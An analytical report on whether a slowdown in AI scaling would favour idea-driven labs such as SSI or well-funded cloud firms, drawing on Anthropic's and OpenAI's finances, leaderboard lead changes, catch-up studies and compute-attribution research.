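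Both companies are also scaling up. Nvidia announced that the gigawatt planned in its partnership with Thinking Machines would support the training of frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, SSI had relied mainly on Google's TPUs and wants Nvidia's chips because, in Sutskever's words, it now has research "worthy of scaling up". He told Patel that a firm does not need the most compute to prove an idea, but that more compute helps to build the best system. On his account, a good idea may only give a small firm the chance to compete on compute.

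### Whether discoveries need large experiments

Several important discoveries took little computing power. Sutskever points out that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program he helped create, ran on two graphics chips. The researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment, which he thinks equal about two of today's. He adds that o1 probably did not use an especially large amount of compute either.

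Epoch AI replies that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. The two arguments are compatible, because the Transformer's inventors worked at a rich company but did not need hardware that only a rich company could afford. Google may have contributed mainly by hiring good researchers and giving them time. Scaling laws are a clearer case for large budgets, because finding them meant training many models of different sizes.

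A large budget may matter more for recognising a discovery than for making it. Patel asked how SSI, with 50 ideas, would know which was the next Transformer. He said researchers had built on the Transformer because it kept working at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A firm that tested the Transformer only at small scale would underestimate it, because its advantage grows with compute. A small firm relying on such tests could reject its best idea, or spend years on one that stops working in larger models.

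Sutskever relies partly on judgement when an experiment fails, because a researcher often cannot tell whether the idea is wrong or the code has a bug. He says he decides when to keep going based on a strong belief, inspired by the brain, about how AI ought to work. This would save compute if the belief were right, but it could also keep a firm working on a bad idea for longer.

He also argues that SSI's disadvantage in research compute is smaller than its funding suggests, because larger companies spend much of their money on serving customers and building products and split the rest among many projects. Patel answered that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, while SSI had raised only $3 billion in total. The difference has probably grown since. If OpenAI still devotes half its compute to development, its 2026 plan implies spending about $25 billion on development,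 roughly three times what SSI has now raised.

High spending on experiments does not prove that discoveries require it, since rich companies might run many experiments of little value. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which have good reason to avoid waste, also spend heavily on experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that two changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, account for most of the algorithmic progress they could explain. A single idea can therefore contribute a great deal, but such ideas are rare, and both came from Google's labs.

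### How long an idea gives a lead

Reasoning models are the best recent test of this view. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The table shows how soon other developers released theirs, some also as previews.

| Developer | Model | Release | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 2.5 |
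| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 5.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |

OpenAI was the only developer with a reasoning model for just over two months, and within six months it had at least six competitors. DeepSeek was the first to respond, so a follower did not need a huge budget. But Google took the highest score, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed o1 on the ECI by April 2025, at most seven months after o1-preview. If a small firm invented the next such method, other small firms might therefore copy it first, and a rich one might overtake it soon afterwards.

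These counts begin at release, and OpenAI must have had the method for some time before. A firm that did not need to sell its model could keep a discovery private for longer. SSI originally planned to build superintelligence without releasing weaker products first. Sutskever sees staying out of the daily competition as one attraction of this plan, but he has become less sure of it, partly because he now thinks the public should see powerful AI as it develops. Globes reports that some investors are thought to be pressing SSI for progress towards a launch.

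Reasoning may also have been unusually easy to copy. OpenAI had said that it used reinforcement learning to train o1 to think at length before answering, which gave competitors a starting point. Sutskever expects competitors to learn less from the next breakthrough. They would see that something different was possible and then have to work out how to do it. He still expects them to produce similar systems after a while and push prices down.

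Patel doubts that competitors would always get the chance to catch up. If the breakthrough were a model that learns on the job, as a person does, its owner could send copies into many occupations and combine what they learn, so even a few months' head start might keep growing. Sutskever expects companies to specialise instead. One might use a great deal of compute to become excellent at litigation, and rivals would rather master another field than repeat that work. Patel points out that this requires several companies to have such models at about the same time. Sutskever calls the objection valid but says his intuition is still that things would not go the way Patel describes. Patel's outcome would be more plausible if an owner could keep such a model to itself for a year than if competitors followed as quickly as they did with o1.

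### When researchers leave

A company can also lose an idea when the people who understand it leave. Two of Thinking Machines' co-founders, Lilian Weng and Luke Metz, have gone back to OpenAI. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, but Sutskever refused. His co-founder Daniel Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever says nobody else from SSI went with Gross. Some new labs may be bought whole. Zvi's *AI #190* lists a plan by Nvidia to acquire one of them, Reflection.

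Researchers move between large and small developers, and some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France. But Epoch AI thinks the richest developers probably have the best people, because they can pay more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. SSI and Thinking Machines can offer more freedom and shares that might become very valuable, but they compete with companies whose shares have already made many employees rich.

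Hiring famous researchers has not been enough to put Meta in the lead. Meta recruited heavily for its new Superintelligence Labs in 2025 and had plenty of compute, but in September 2026 its best model was still at least five ECI points behind Anthropic's. A newer model, Muse Wonder, had excellent benchmark results in October, but Zvi found their presentation suspicious and thought it was too early to judge. New teams may need more than a year to produce their best work, so Meta's results are stronger evidence that hiring talent doesn't bring quick success than that talent doesn't matter.

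## The view that cash, chips and customers would decide

On this view, a stall would favour companies that already have cash, chips and customers, chiefly Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta can use its advertising income to support its new lab until the lab improves. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such income, so they might lose their investors' support in a stall. Parmy Olson, a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, argued for this view in October 2026. Models cost more and more to build while the price of using them falls, and she thinks this is shifting power to the companies that sell and run them.

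### Why a stall might favour the cloud companies

A developer whose model is clearly the best can charge much more than the model costs to run. If progress slows and several models become about equally good, customers can pick the cheapest, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of compute. The company with the cheapest compute can then profit at a price where its rivals can't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies sell equally good models. One rents compute for $12 million a year per megawatt, while the other uses its own chips and data centres at a cost of $8 million. If revenue per megawatt falls to $12 million, the first company has nothing left to pay for training its next model, while the second still makes $4 million. Google is closest to the second company's position because it has its own chips, called TPUs, and it also earns money from rivals that use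 them. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic plans to spend $125–150 billion on Google's chips in addition to its fixed commitments.

Cloud companies also control much of the route to customers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Amazon's marketplace offers both Claude and OpenAI's models, and Amazon earns money whichever a business chooses. In spring 2026, several business leaders told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch (*AI's endless game of thrones*). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to compute, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

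Google can also build its models into products that people already use. In November 2025 its Gemini chatbot had 650 million monthly users, according to Mint, and Google was using the new Gemini 3 model to improve its search engine. ChatGPT had more, with 800 million weekly users, but OpenAI had no older product to help attract them.

Microsoft and Amazon could profit from a stall without ever having the best model. Google is the only one of the three with a lab that is clearly at the frontier, so it is the most likely to turn a financial advantage into a lead in capability. It could keep training new models after its rivals had to cut back.

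The argument about prices is strongest if returns to compute fall and models become similar. If compute stops growing instead, the leader may keep its advantage and continue to charge more. Google's main advantage would then be that it could wait longer than companies that depend on investors.

### What the accounts show

Anthropic's finances are the best documented because it had to publish them before selling shares. OpenAI is still private, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the writer Ed Zitron and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Alphabet and Meta combine their AI labs' results with those of their other businesses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the labs make money.

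The table's figures for Anthropic and for SpaceX's share sale come mainly from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Alphabet's fundraising plan comes from Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and the details of OpenAI's listing and Meta's funding come from Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

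| Company | Recent results | New capital | Compute bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion, January–September 2026 | About $105 billion in November 2026 | $895.4 billion in commitments, to 2045 |
| OpenAI | Revenue of $13.1 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 (leaked) | Plans to delay its listing until 2027 | Expects to spend about $750 billion by 2030 |
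| Alphabet | Profitable, but spent about $9 billion more than it earned in cash in the third quarter of 2026 | Announced plans to raise $80 billion | Owns most of the chips its lab uses |
| Meta | Advertising profits pay for its AI lab | Seeking new funding for data centres | Owns most of the chips its lab uses |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | One customer, reportedly Anthropic, provided 34.5% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $85.7 billion in June 2026 | Owns its chips and rents some to Anthropic |

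In 2025 OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Microsoft thus collected a large income from a developer that was losing money, much as Olson's argument would predict. By July 2026, however, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about three times its 2025 total. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that people in the industry thought OpenAI could start making a profit in the third quarter. OpenAI has not released accounts that would confirm or refute this.

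Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules required it to record the charge as those shares became more valuable. Its operating loss was only $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

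The weak point in Anthropic's accounts is that it has committed to spending billions on compute without similar commitments from many of its customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which could cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in that quarter alone. It is now offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Losing even a few large customers would hurt, because the top five provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

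### Anthropic's listing

The share sale in November 2026 tested whether investors would keep funding a company like this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that share prices had fallen sharply around the world as investors began to doubt that debt-funded spending on AI would pay off soon enough. Some investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

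Anthropic's first share sale was still the largest on record, not counting the extra shares that companies can sell when demand is high. The company had planned to charge $70–78 a share but sold about 980 million shares at $83, raising $81.3 billion. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June before extra shares took its total to $85.7 billion. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale. On 19 November the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, above the sale price even though American share indexes hit seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

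Anthropic itself raised about $79.4 billion in the public sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. With the private sale and the $131.8 billion it held in September, it has about $237 billion. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* puts its commitments at $69.8 billion for the year to September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic could therefore pay just over half of its commitments to 2030 without selling anything.

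This makes a sudden failure much less likely, but it doesn't show that investors would pay for another round during a stall. The offer price valued the company, including employees' options, at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if buyers expect much more growth. If Anthropic ran short of money, a rich supplier could not simply take it over, because its seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share.

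### Ordering compute a year too early

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Dario Amodei described the danger of ordering too much compute. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. At that pace it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But Anthropic had to order its compute a year or two in advance.

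Amodei said that if he ordered $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue reached only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach only $250 billion. He therefore ordered less, and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers if growth stayed at its fastest. Fortune (2026) also reported this choice. Anthropic later ran short of compute and covered the gap with expensive short-term purchases, so it did not order too much for 2026.

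Amodei also gave a simplified model of a developer's profits. The developer pays $100 billion for compute and expects to use half for training and half to serve customers, who would bring in $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, revenue falls to $75 billion and the developer loses $25 billion. It then has $75 billion worth of compute for training instead of $50 billion, so it can train a stronger model. In a stall caused by falling returns, however, the extra compute would improve the model very little.

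#### A stress test

Anthropic's figures for the third quarter of 2026 are a starting point for examining the case of a developer that orders too much compute. Revenue was about $17 billion, up 47 percent from the previous quarter. Compute and infrastructure cost about $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Other costs were about a third of revenue, excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme.

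Suppose a developer of this size orders enough compute for revenue to keep growing by 47 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Revenue instead grows half as fast, by 23.5 percent a quarter, or 2.3-fold a year. Other costs stay at a third of revenue, and the developer cannot cancel its orders. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter | Expected revenue | Compute ordered | Actual revenue | Profit or loss |
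|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.0 | 10.0 | 17.0 | +1.3 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 14.7 | 21.0 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 36.7 | 21.6 | 25.9 | −4.3 |
| 3 | 54.0 | 31.8 | 32.0 | −10.4 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 46.7 | 39.5 | −20.3 |

The developer expected a profit of about $15 billion over the year but instead loses about $36 billion, although its revenue has more than doubled. It also cannot stop the losses quickly. Even with a lead time of 12 months, the short end of Anthropic's usual range, a developer that stopped increasing its orders after the second quarter would receive growing deliveries until the sixth. By then it would have lost about $133 billion, slightly more than all the cash Anthropic held in September. The last of those deliveries might be impossible to fill, because one company would need so much of the world's chip supply.

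Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for compute over four quarters, compared with $115 billion for the developer in the table. If Anthropic's revenue grew by 23.5 percent a quarter, it would take in about $118 billion over the year and make about $9 billion after paying for its committed compute and other costs. The commitments may exclude compute it rents and can cancel at short notice, such as SpaceX's. A full year of this rent would cost about $37 billion and turn the profit into a loss of $28 billion, which Anthropic could easily cover from its cash.

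Even with no growth and SpaceX's rent included, Anthropic would lose about $62 billion in the year, roughly a quarter of its cash. The later years are more dangerous because its commitments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To pay for them out of sales, with other costs still at a third of revenue, it would need about $174 billion in annual revenue, 2.6 times the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could therefore survive much slower growth, but several years without growth would probably force it to renegotiate its contracts or find new investors.

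OpenAI may have less room for error. It had lower revenue than Anthropic in the summer and expects to spend more by 2030. In the spring, Axios cited a report by The Information that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future compute contracts if revenue did not grow faster. OpenAI's sales have grown quickly since then, so her concern may be less urgent now.

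### Signs of price competition

Businesses are already moving some work to cheaper models. In September 2026 Enterprise Technology Research surveyed 200 companies and found that open-weight models handled more than a third of their AI tokens, up from 23 percent a year earlier. The companies expected the share to reach 41 percent within a year.

Microsoft and Meta, two of Anthropic's largest customers, have also cut their internal use of Claude over the past year and switched to their own tools to save money. Dylan Patel repeated a rumour that Meta had at one point provided as much as 10 percent of Anthropic's business. Both companies are unusual customers because they can build their own models, but they are also the kind of large buyer that a developer would most want to keep.

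Developers have responded by cutting prices. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic lowered the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5. Morningstar, an investment research firm, calculates that the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97 percent since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents.

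Falling prices do not necessarily reduce revenue. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks total spending on AI would hold up even after another 90 percent price cut if use kept growing at its present pace. But developers would have to serve ten times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and had $16.3 billion in revenue. If it had served ten times as many tokens for the same revenue, at the same cost per token, it would have spent $24 billion and lost money before paying for any research.

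This is an extreme case, because the cost per token has also been falling, but it shows how cloud companies could do well while developers struggled. A cloud company earns money from the growing volume of computing, whereas a developer has to sell tokens for more than they cost to produce. Olson discusses a chart from the trading firm Citadel Securities that shows compute becoming more expensive and tokens becoming cheaper, both of which put pressure on the developer's margin.

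Token counts can overstate the threat from open-weight models. If these models cost a tenth as much per token as closed ones, a third of all tokens would account for only about 5 percent of spending. Yeni Şafak cites figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, that show a similar gap between usage and spending. Between April and August, open models' share of Vercel's text traffic rose from 13 percent to over half, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money. Since Anthropic handled less than half of the traffic, customers paid it, on average, at least about twice as much per token as they paid other developers.

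### Why OpenAI and Anthropic might stay ahead

People who predicted that these companies would run out of money have so far underestimated their sales. In late 2025 Anthropic expected to become profitable in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, but it reported its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. It also reached its revenue target for the end of 2026 eight months early. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from about 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 in September 2026. Such broad growth would be hard to explain if businesses were content with any reasonably good model.

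Customers still pay more for the newest models. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth in the third quarter partly to customers disliking several versions of Opus and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, sales still depend heavily on quality. But a company that earns most of its money from new models needs each one to be noticeably better than what customers already have, and in a stall new models might not be.

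Dylan Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will win the contest for chips as well. He estimates that renting compute costs $10–15 million a year per megawatt, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt used to serve customers. Anthropic can therefore outbid almost anyone. He expects the two companies to take 40–50 percent of the compute added in 2027 and to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. In an early example of an owner choosing the highest bidder over its own lab, SpaceX decided to rent chips to a competitor.

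The forecast depends on the two companies keeping better models than everyone else. Patel says almost anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi, rent chips and earn more than the rent. If Claude were no better than Kimi, Anthropic could charge no more for it and could not outbid other buyers for chips. He already sees a mild version of this when the companies keep their best models private over safety concerns and competing models catch up with the ones on sale. Rent could also rise to $25–50 million per megawatt if the two companies tried to buy most of the new supply, and the increase would go to the owners of data centres.

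#### How much the cloud companies could lose

A crisis at OpenAI or Anthropic would also hurt the cloud companies. Amazon and Google each own shares in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has also promised each of them more than $100 billion for computing, and they earn money by reselling Claude. A collapse would reduce the value of the shares and both sources of revenue at once. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI disappoints, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives.

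They would still be more likely to survive. Google could write off its Anthropic shares and keep its search engine, while Anthropic's only business is AI. A cloud company would also keep its data centres if a tenant defaulted, although in a stall it might have to rent them out for much less. SpaceX is in a weaker position than Google because it depends heavily on one tenant.

#### Why Google has not stayed in front

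Google has had cash, chips and customers throughout the AI boom but has not stayed in the lead. After Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, investors and customers treated Google as the leader. By spring, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses and was attracting the most attention. In June, Axios warned that Google's plan to raise $80 billion could cut Anthropic's lead short, but in September Google's best model still trailed those of Anthropic and OpenAI on the ECI.

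This record is good evidence that wealth does not guarantee the best model when every developer can raise money. Anthropic could raise billions of dollars whenever it needed to, including from Google, so Google's cash gave it little advantage. If a stall frightened investors, Google could keep training models with its advertising income after Anthropic and OpenAI had to cut back, though no downturn has yet tested this.

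## What measured gaps and past disappointments show

Scaling has never stalled across the board, so nobody has seen who leads afterwards. The indirect evidence comes from records of how often the lead has changed and how far behind the followers are, and from 2025, when several companies spent heavily on very large models that disappointed.

### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 topped the ECI for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

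The contest was less open than these figures suggest, because many of the changes were between models from the same company. At OpenAI, for example, o1 replaced o1-mini and GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. Judging by the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI led from September 2024 to June 2026 except for two periods of about three weeks, when Google was ahead with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic twice came within about a third of a point, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June.

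Most changes of leader also involved small gains. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader in June 2026, scored about 35 points more than GPT-4, so the 17 changes raised the record by an average of about two points each. The margin of error on a top score is about three points, and Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader. Recalculating the index can change which model is first. GPT-5.5 Pro led Fable 5 by 0.3 points in the June data, but Fable 5 was ahead of every OpenAI model in the September data.

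Frequent changes in first place show that a developer cannot stay ahead for long without releasing something better. A two-point lead is about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate, so the closest rivals are never far behind. But two or three companies could keep trading first place while everyone else fell further back.

In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong discusses a claim that the top model's lead over other models has shrunk from 26 percent to 6 percent. If that is true, he takes it as a sign that models are becoming a commodity. But percentages mean little on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because its zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI had set its two reference scores at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same gap in points would be a much larger percentage.

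### Crowding on LM Arena

The most detailed evidence that followers are catching up comes from LM Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which were first used in chess. A model rated *d* points above another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, which is 64 percent for a 100-point lead and 76 percent for a 200-point lead.

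*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) covers 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. It uses ratings in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. From July 2024 to September 2026, the average gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53 percent. The average gap to the 20th fell by 61 percent, and the average gap to the 50th fell by 66 percent.

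Some of this would have happened even if no developer had caught up. As more models join a list, the one in 50th place tends to be closer to the top, and a single developer can fill several places. Raman and colleagues therefore also counted developers. The number with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, and the number with one within 200 points rose 1.4-fold. These counts are better evidence of crowding, although newly founded companies could also have raised them.

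#### The catch-up coefficient

Raman and colleagues also examined 106 times when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. When a developer trailed its best rival in a category by 10 points more than usual, its next model improved by 4.8 points more in that category, a catch-up coefficient of 0.48. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and largest for weaker models.

Random errors in the ratings could produce a similar pattern. A model with unlucky votes would seem far behind, and its successor would seem to have improved a lot. To check, Raman and colleagues split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the models separately on each. Luck alone produced a coefficient of about 0.1. The votes came from four months of 2025, but the result makes it unlikely that luck explains most of the 0.48.

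The calculation allows each developer its own usual rate of improvement in each category, so a coefficient of 0.48 does not mean that the gap halves with every release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader gains 30 points with each release, while a follower gains 6 points plus 0.48 times the gap. If the gap is 50 points, the follower also gains 30, so the gap stays at 50. If the leader's gains then fell to 10 points per release, the gap would eventually shrink to about 8.

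The catch-up view predicts this result for a stall, but the result depends on the follower still gaining its 6 points. If those gains came from copying the leader, they would fall too, and the gap would shrink less.

The coefficient was 0.46 for releases in 2025 and 0.85 for those in 2026, so catching up may have become faster. But each developer had only three or four releases in 2026, so its usual gap is hard to estimate, which tends to make the coefficient too high.

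When Raman and colleagues compared categories within the same release, the coefficient rose to 0.95. Developers seem to be very good at fixing an unusual weakness in one category, which is easier than matching a rival that is better at everything.

#### Lasting differences

Developers' models still have different strengths. Raman and colleagues compared each developer's rating in a category with what its overall strength would predict. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer did better than predicted in every quarter, or worse in every quarter. Anthropic's models were always relatively weak on English-language questions, and those of the Canadian company Cohere were always relatively strong in creative writing. Google and Meta tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and OpenAI and Anthropic in following instructions and handling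 long questions. These differences grew at first but have since shrunk.

Customers have also spread their work across more companies. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, the effective number of AI developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. The effective number is how many equal-sized developers would produce the same concentration of use. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, and large businesses often buy directly from a developer or a cloud company.

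#### What human votes can hide

Visitors to LM Arena can vote only on differences they notice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 percent of their questions are hard enough for the better of two models to stand out. It wins 90 percent of those and half of the rest, or 66 percent overall, which gives it a lead of about 115 points. Both models then improve until only 10 percent of the questions are that hard. The better model still wins 90 percent of the hard questions, but it now wins only 54 percent overall, and its lead falls to 28 points.

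Elo ratings have no maximum, but the questions people ask can limit how far apart two models' ratings get. People comparing answers on a website are also unlikely to give the models a task that takes hours and check the results carefully.

Tests of long tasks can show larger differences between models. *AutoLab* (2026) gave models 36 research and engineering tasks that required them to keep improving a piece of work, for example by making a program run faster. Claude Opus 4.6 led by a wide margin in all four categories. Its lead was largest in writing fast code for Nvidia's chips, where most other models scored close to zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, although it was only half a point behind Opus 4.6 on the ECI.

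The models that scored below Opus 4.6 were much closer together. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.50 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.46. A test like this can therefore give opposite impressions of how close the competition is, since Anthropic was far ahead while Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had almost caught up with Google.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test with 21 long engineering tasks, found a similar order in November. On test cases the models could not see while working, Claude Fable 5.2 came first, and the next three models were within a point of one another. Thirteen models scored 10 to 22 points higher on the cases they had been given, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points higher. The order of the three models behind Fable 5.2 also depended on which cases were used. Small differences in rank are therefore weak evidence, particularly if a developer could see the test.

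### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months. It takes the best Chinese score on a given day and counts the time since the American record was last at or below that score, treating scores within a point of each other as equal. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, for example, scored 153.2 in May 2026. The American record had been at about that level until 11 December 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro raised it, so Qwen3.7-Max was just over five months behind. It was eight points behind the current leader.

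The gap between open-weight and closed models also averages eight points, which Epoch AI counts as only four months. At the long-run rate of progress, gaining eight points would take about seven months. The American record rose unusually fast between November 2025 and April 2026, so followers could fall eight points behind in less time. A lag measured in months therefore depends as much on the leaders' recent pace as on the followers' own.

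In its April essay on developers with less compute, Epoch AI judged that both lags had stayed roughly constant. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4, their longest lag.

A constant lag can still mean a growing difference in what models can do. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every seven months, a follower seven months behind can always complete tasks half as long as the leader's, so the difference in hours keeps growing. If task length instead doubled every three and a half months, a follower with the same lag could complete tasks only a quarter as long as the leader's.

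There are also some signs that the lag is growing. The Next Web (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent. The percentages probably refer to Arena ratings, which have an arbitrary zero point like the ECI's, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size. August 2024 may also have been an unusually good month for open models. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, and Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute has grown somewhat.

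Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the argument that Chinese developers had caught up. According to scaling01, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. The State of AI Report noted that summer that Chinese models had reached the top five on LM Arena but none had taken and held first place.

The ECI record did not rise in the summer of 2026, which also provides a very small test of what happens when the leader pauses. The best Chinese model was eight points behind in May and between five and seven and a half points behind in September. The gap narrowed, as the catch-up view predicts, but the change is within the margin of error and three months is too short to count as a stall.

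Customers with modest needs may care less about the lag than about the price. Epoch AI finds that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the frontier on several measures. Those measures are LM Arena and tests with a maximum score, where followers should do best.

### How much of the difference compute explains

Researchers can also compare many models statistically to see whether the better ones simply used more compute. Mertens and colleagues studied 809 models, attributing each one's MMLU-Pro score to its training compute, release period and developer, and treating the remainder as specific to the model. They expressed scores as the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing.

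Compute explained 32 percent of the variation among all the models and 45 percent among those of ten major developers. Differences between developers, which the study calls "secret sauce", explained 14 to 18 percent in its main estimate. A third to almost half of the variation was specific to individual models.

Compute mattered much more for the best scores than for models overall. Mertens and colleagues examined the top models in their first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. They attributed 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute. These figures are compatible with the lower ones for all models, because reaching the top takes a great deal of compute, but two models of similar size can still differ greatly.

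The result depends partly on a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute. The study assumes about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁶, roughly a tenth as much. The table shows how Epoch AI's figure would change the explanation of the rise in log-odds between the two models if the rest of the calculation stayed the same.

| Source of the rise from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | With the study's compute figure | With Epoch AI's compute figure |
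|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | +2.1 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Difference between the developers | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Specific to the two models | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The study's figure makes GPT-4.5 look like a very inefficient use of compute. Using Epoch AI's figure instead removes more than half of that inefficiency, and compute still accounts for most of the improvement. Compute also remained the main source of progress at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the private models whose size they had to take from outside guesses.

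In the study, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 among the major developers' smaller models, but by only 0.47 among their larger ones. This may mean that returns to compute diminish at larger scales, or it may reflect poor estimates of how much compute the largest models used. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change over time in the effect of compute.

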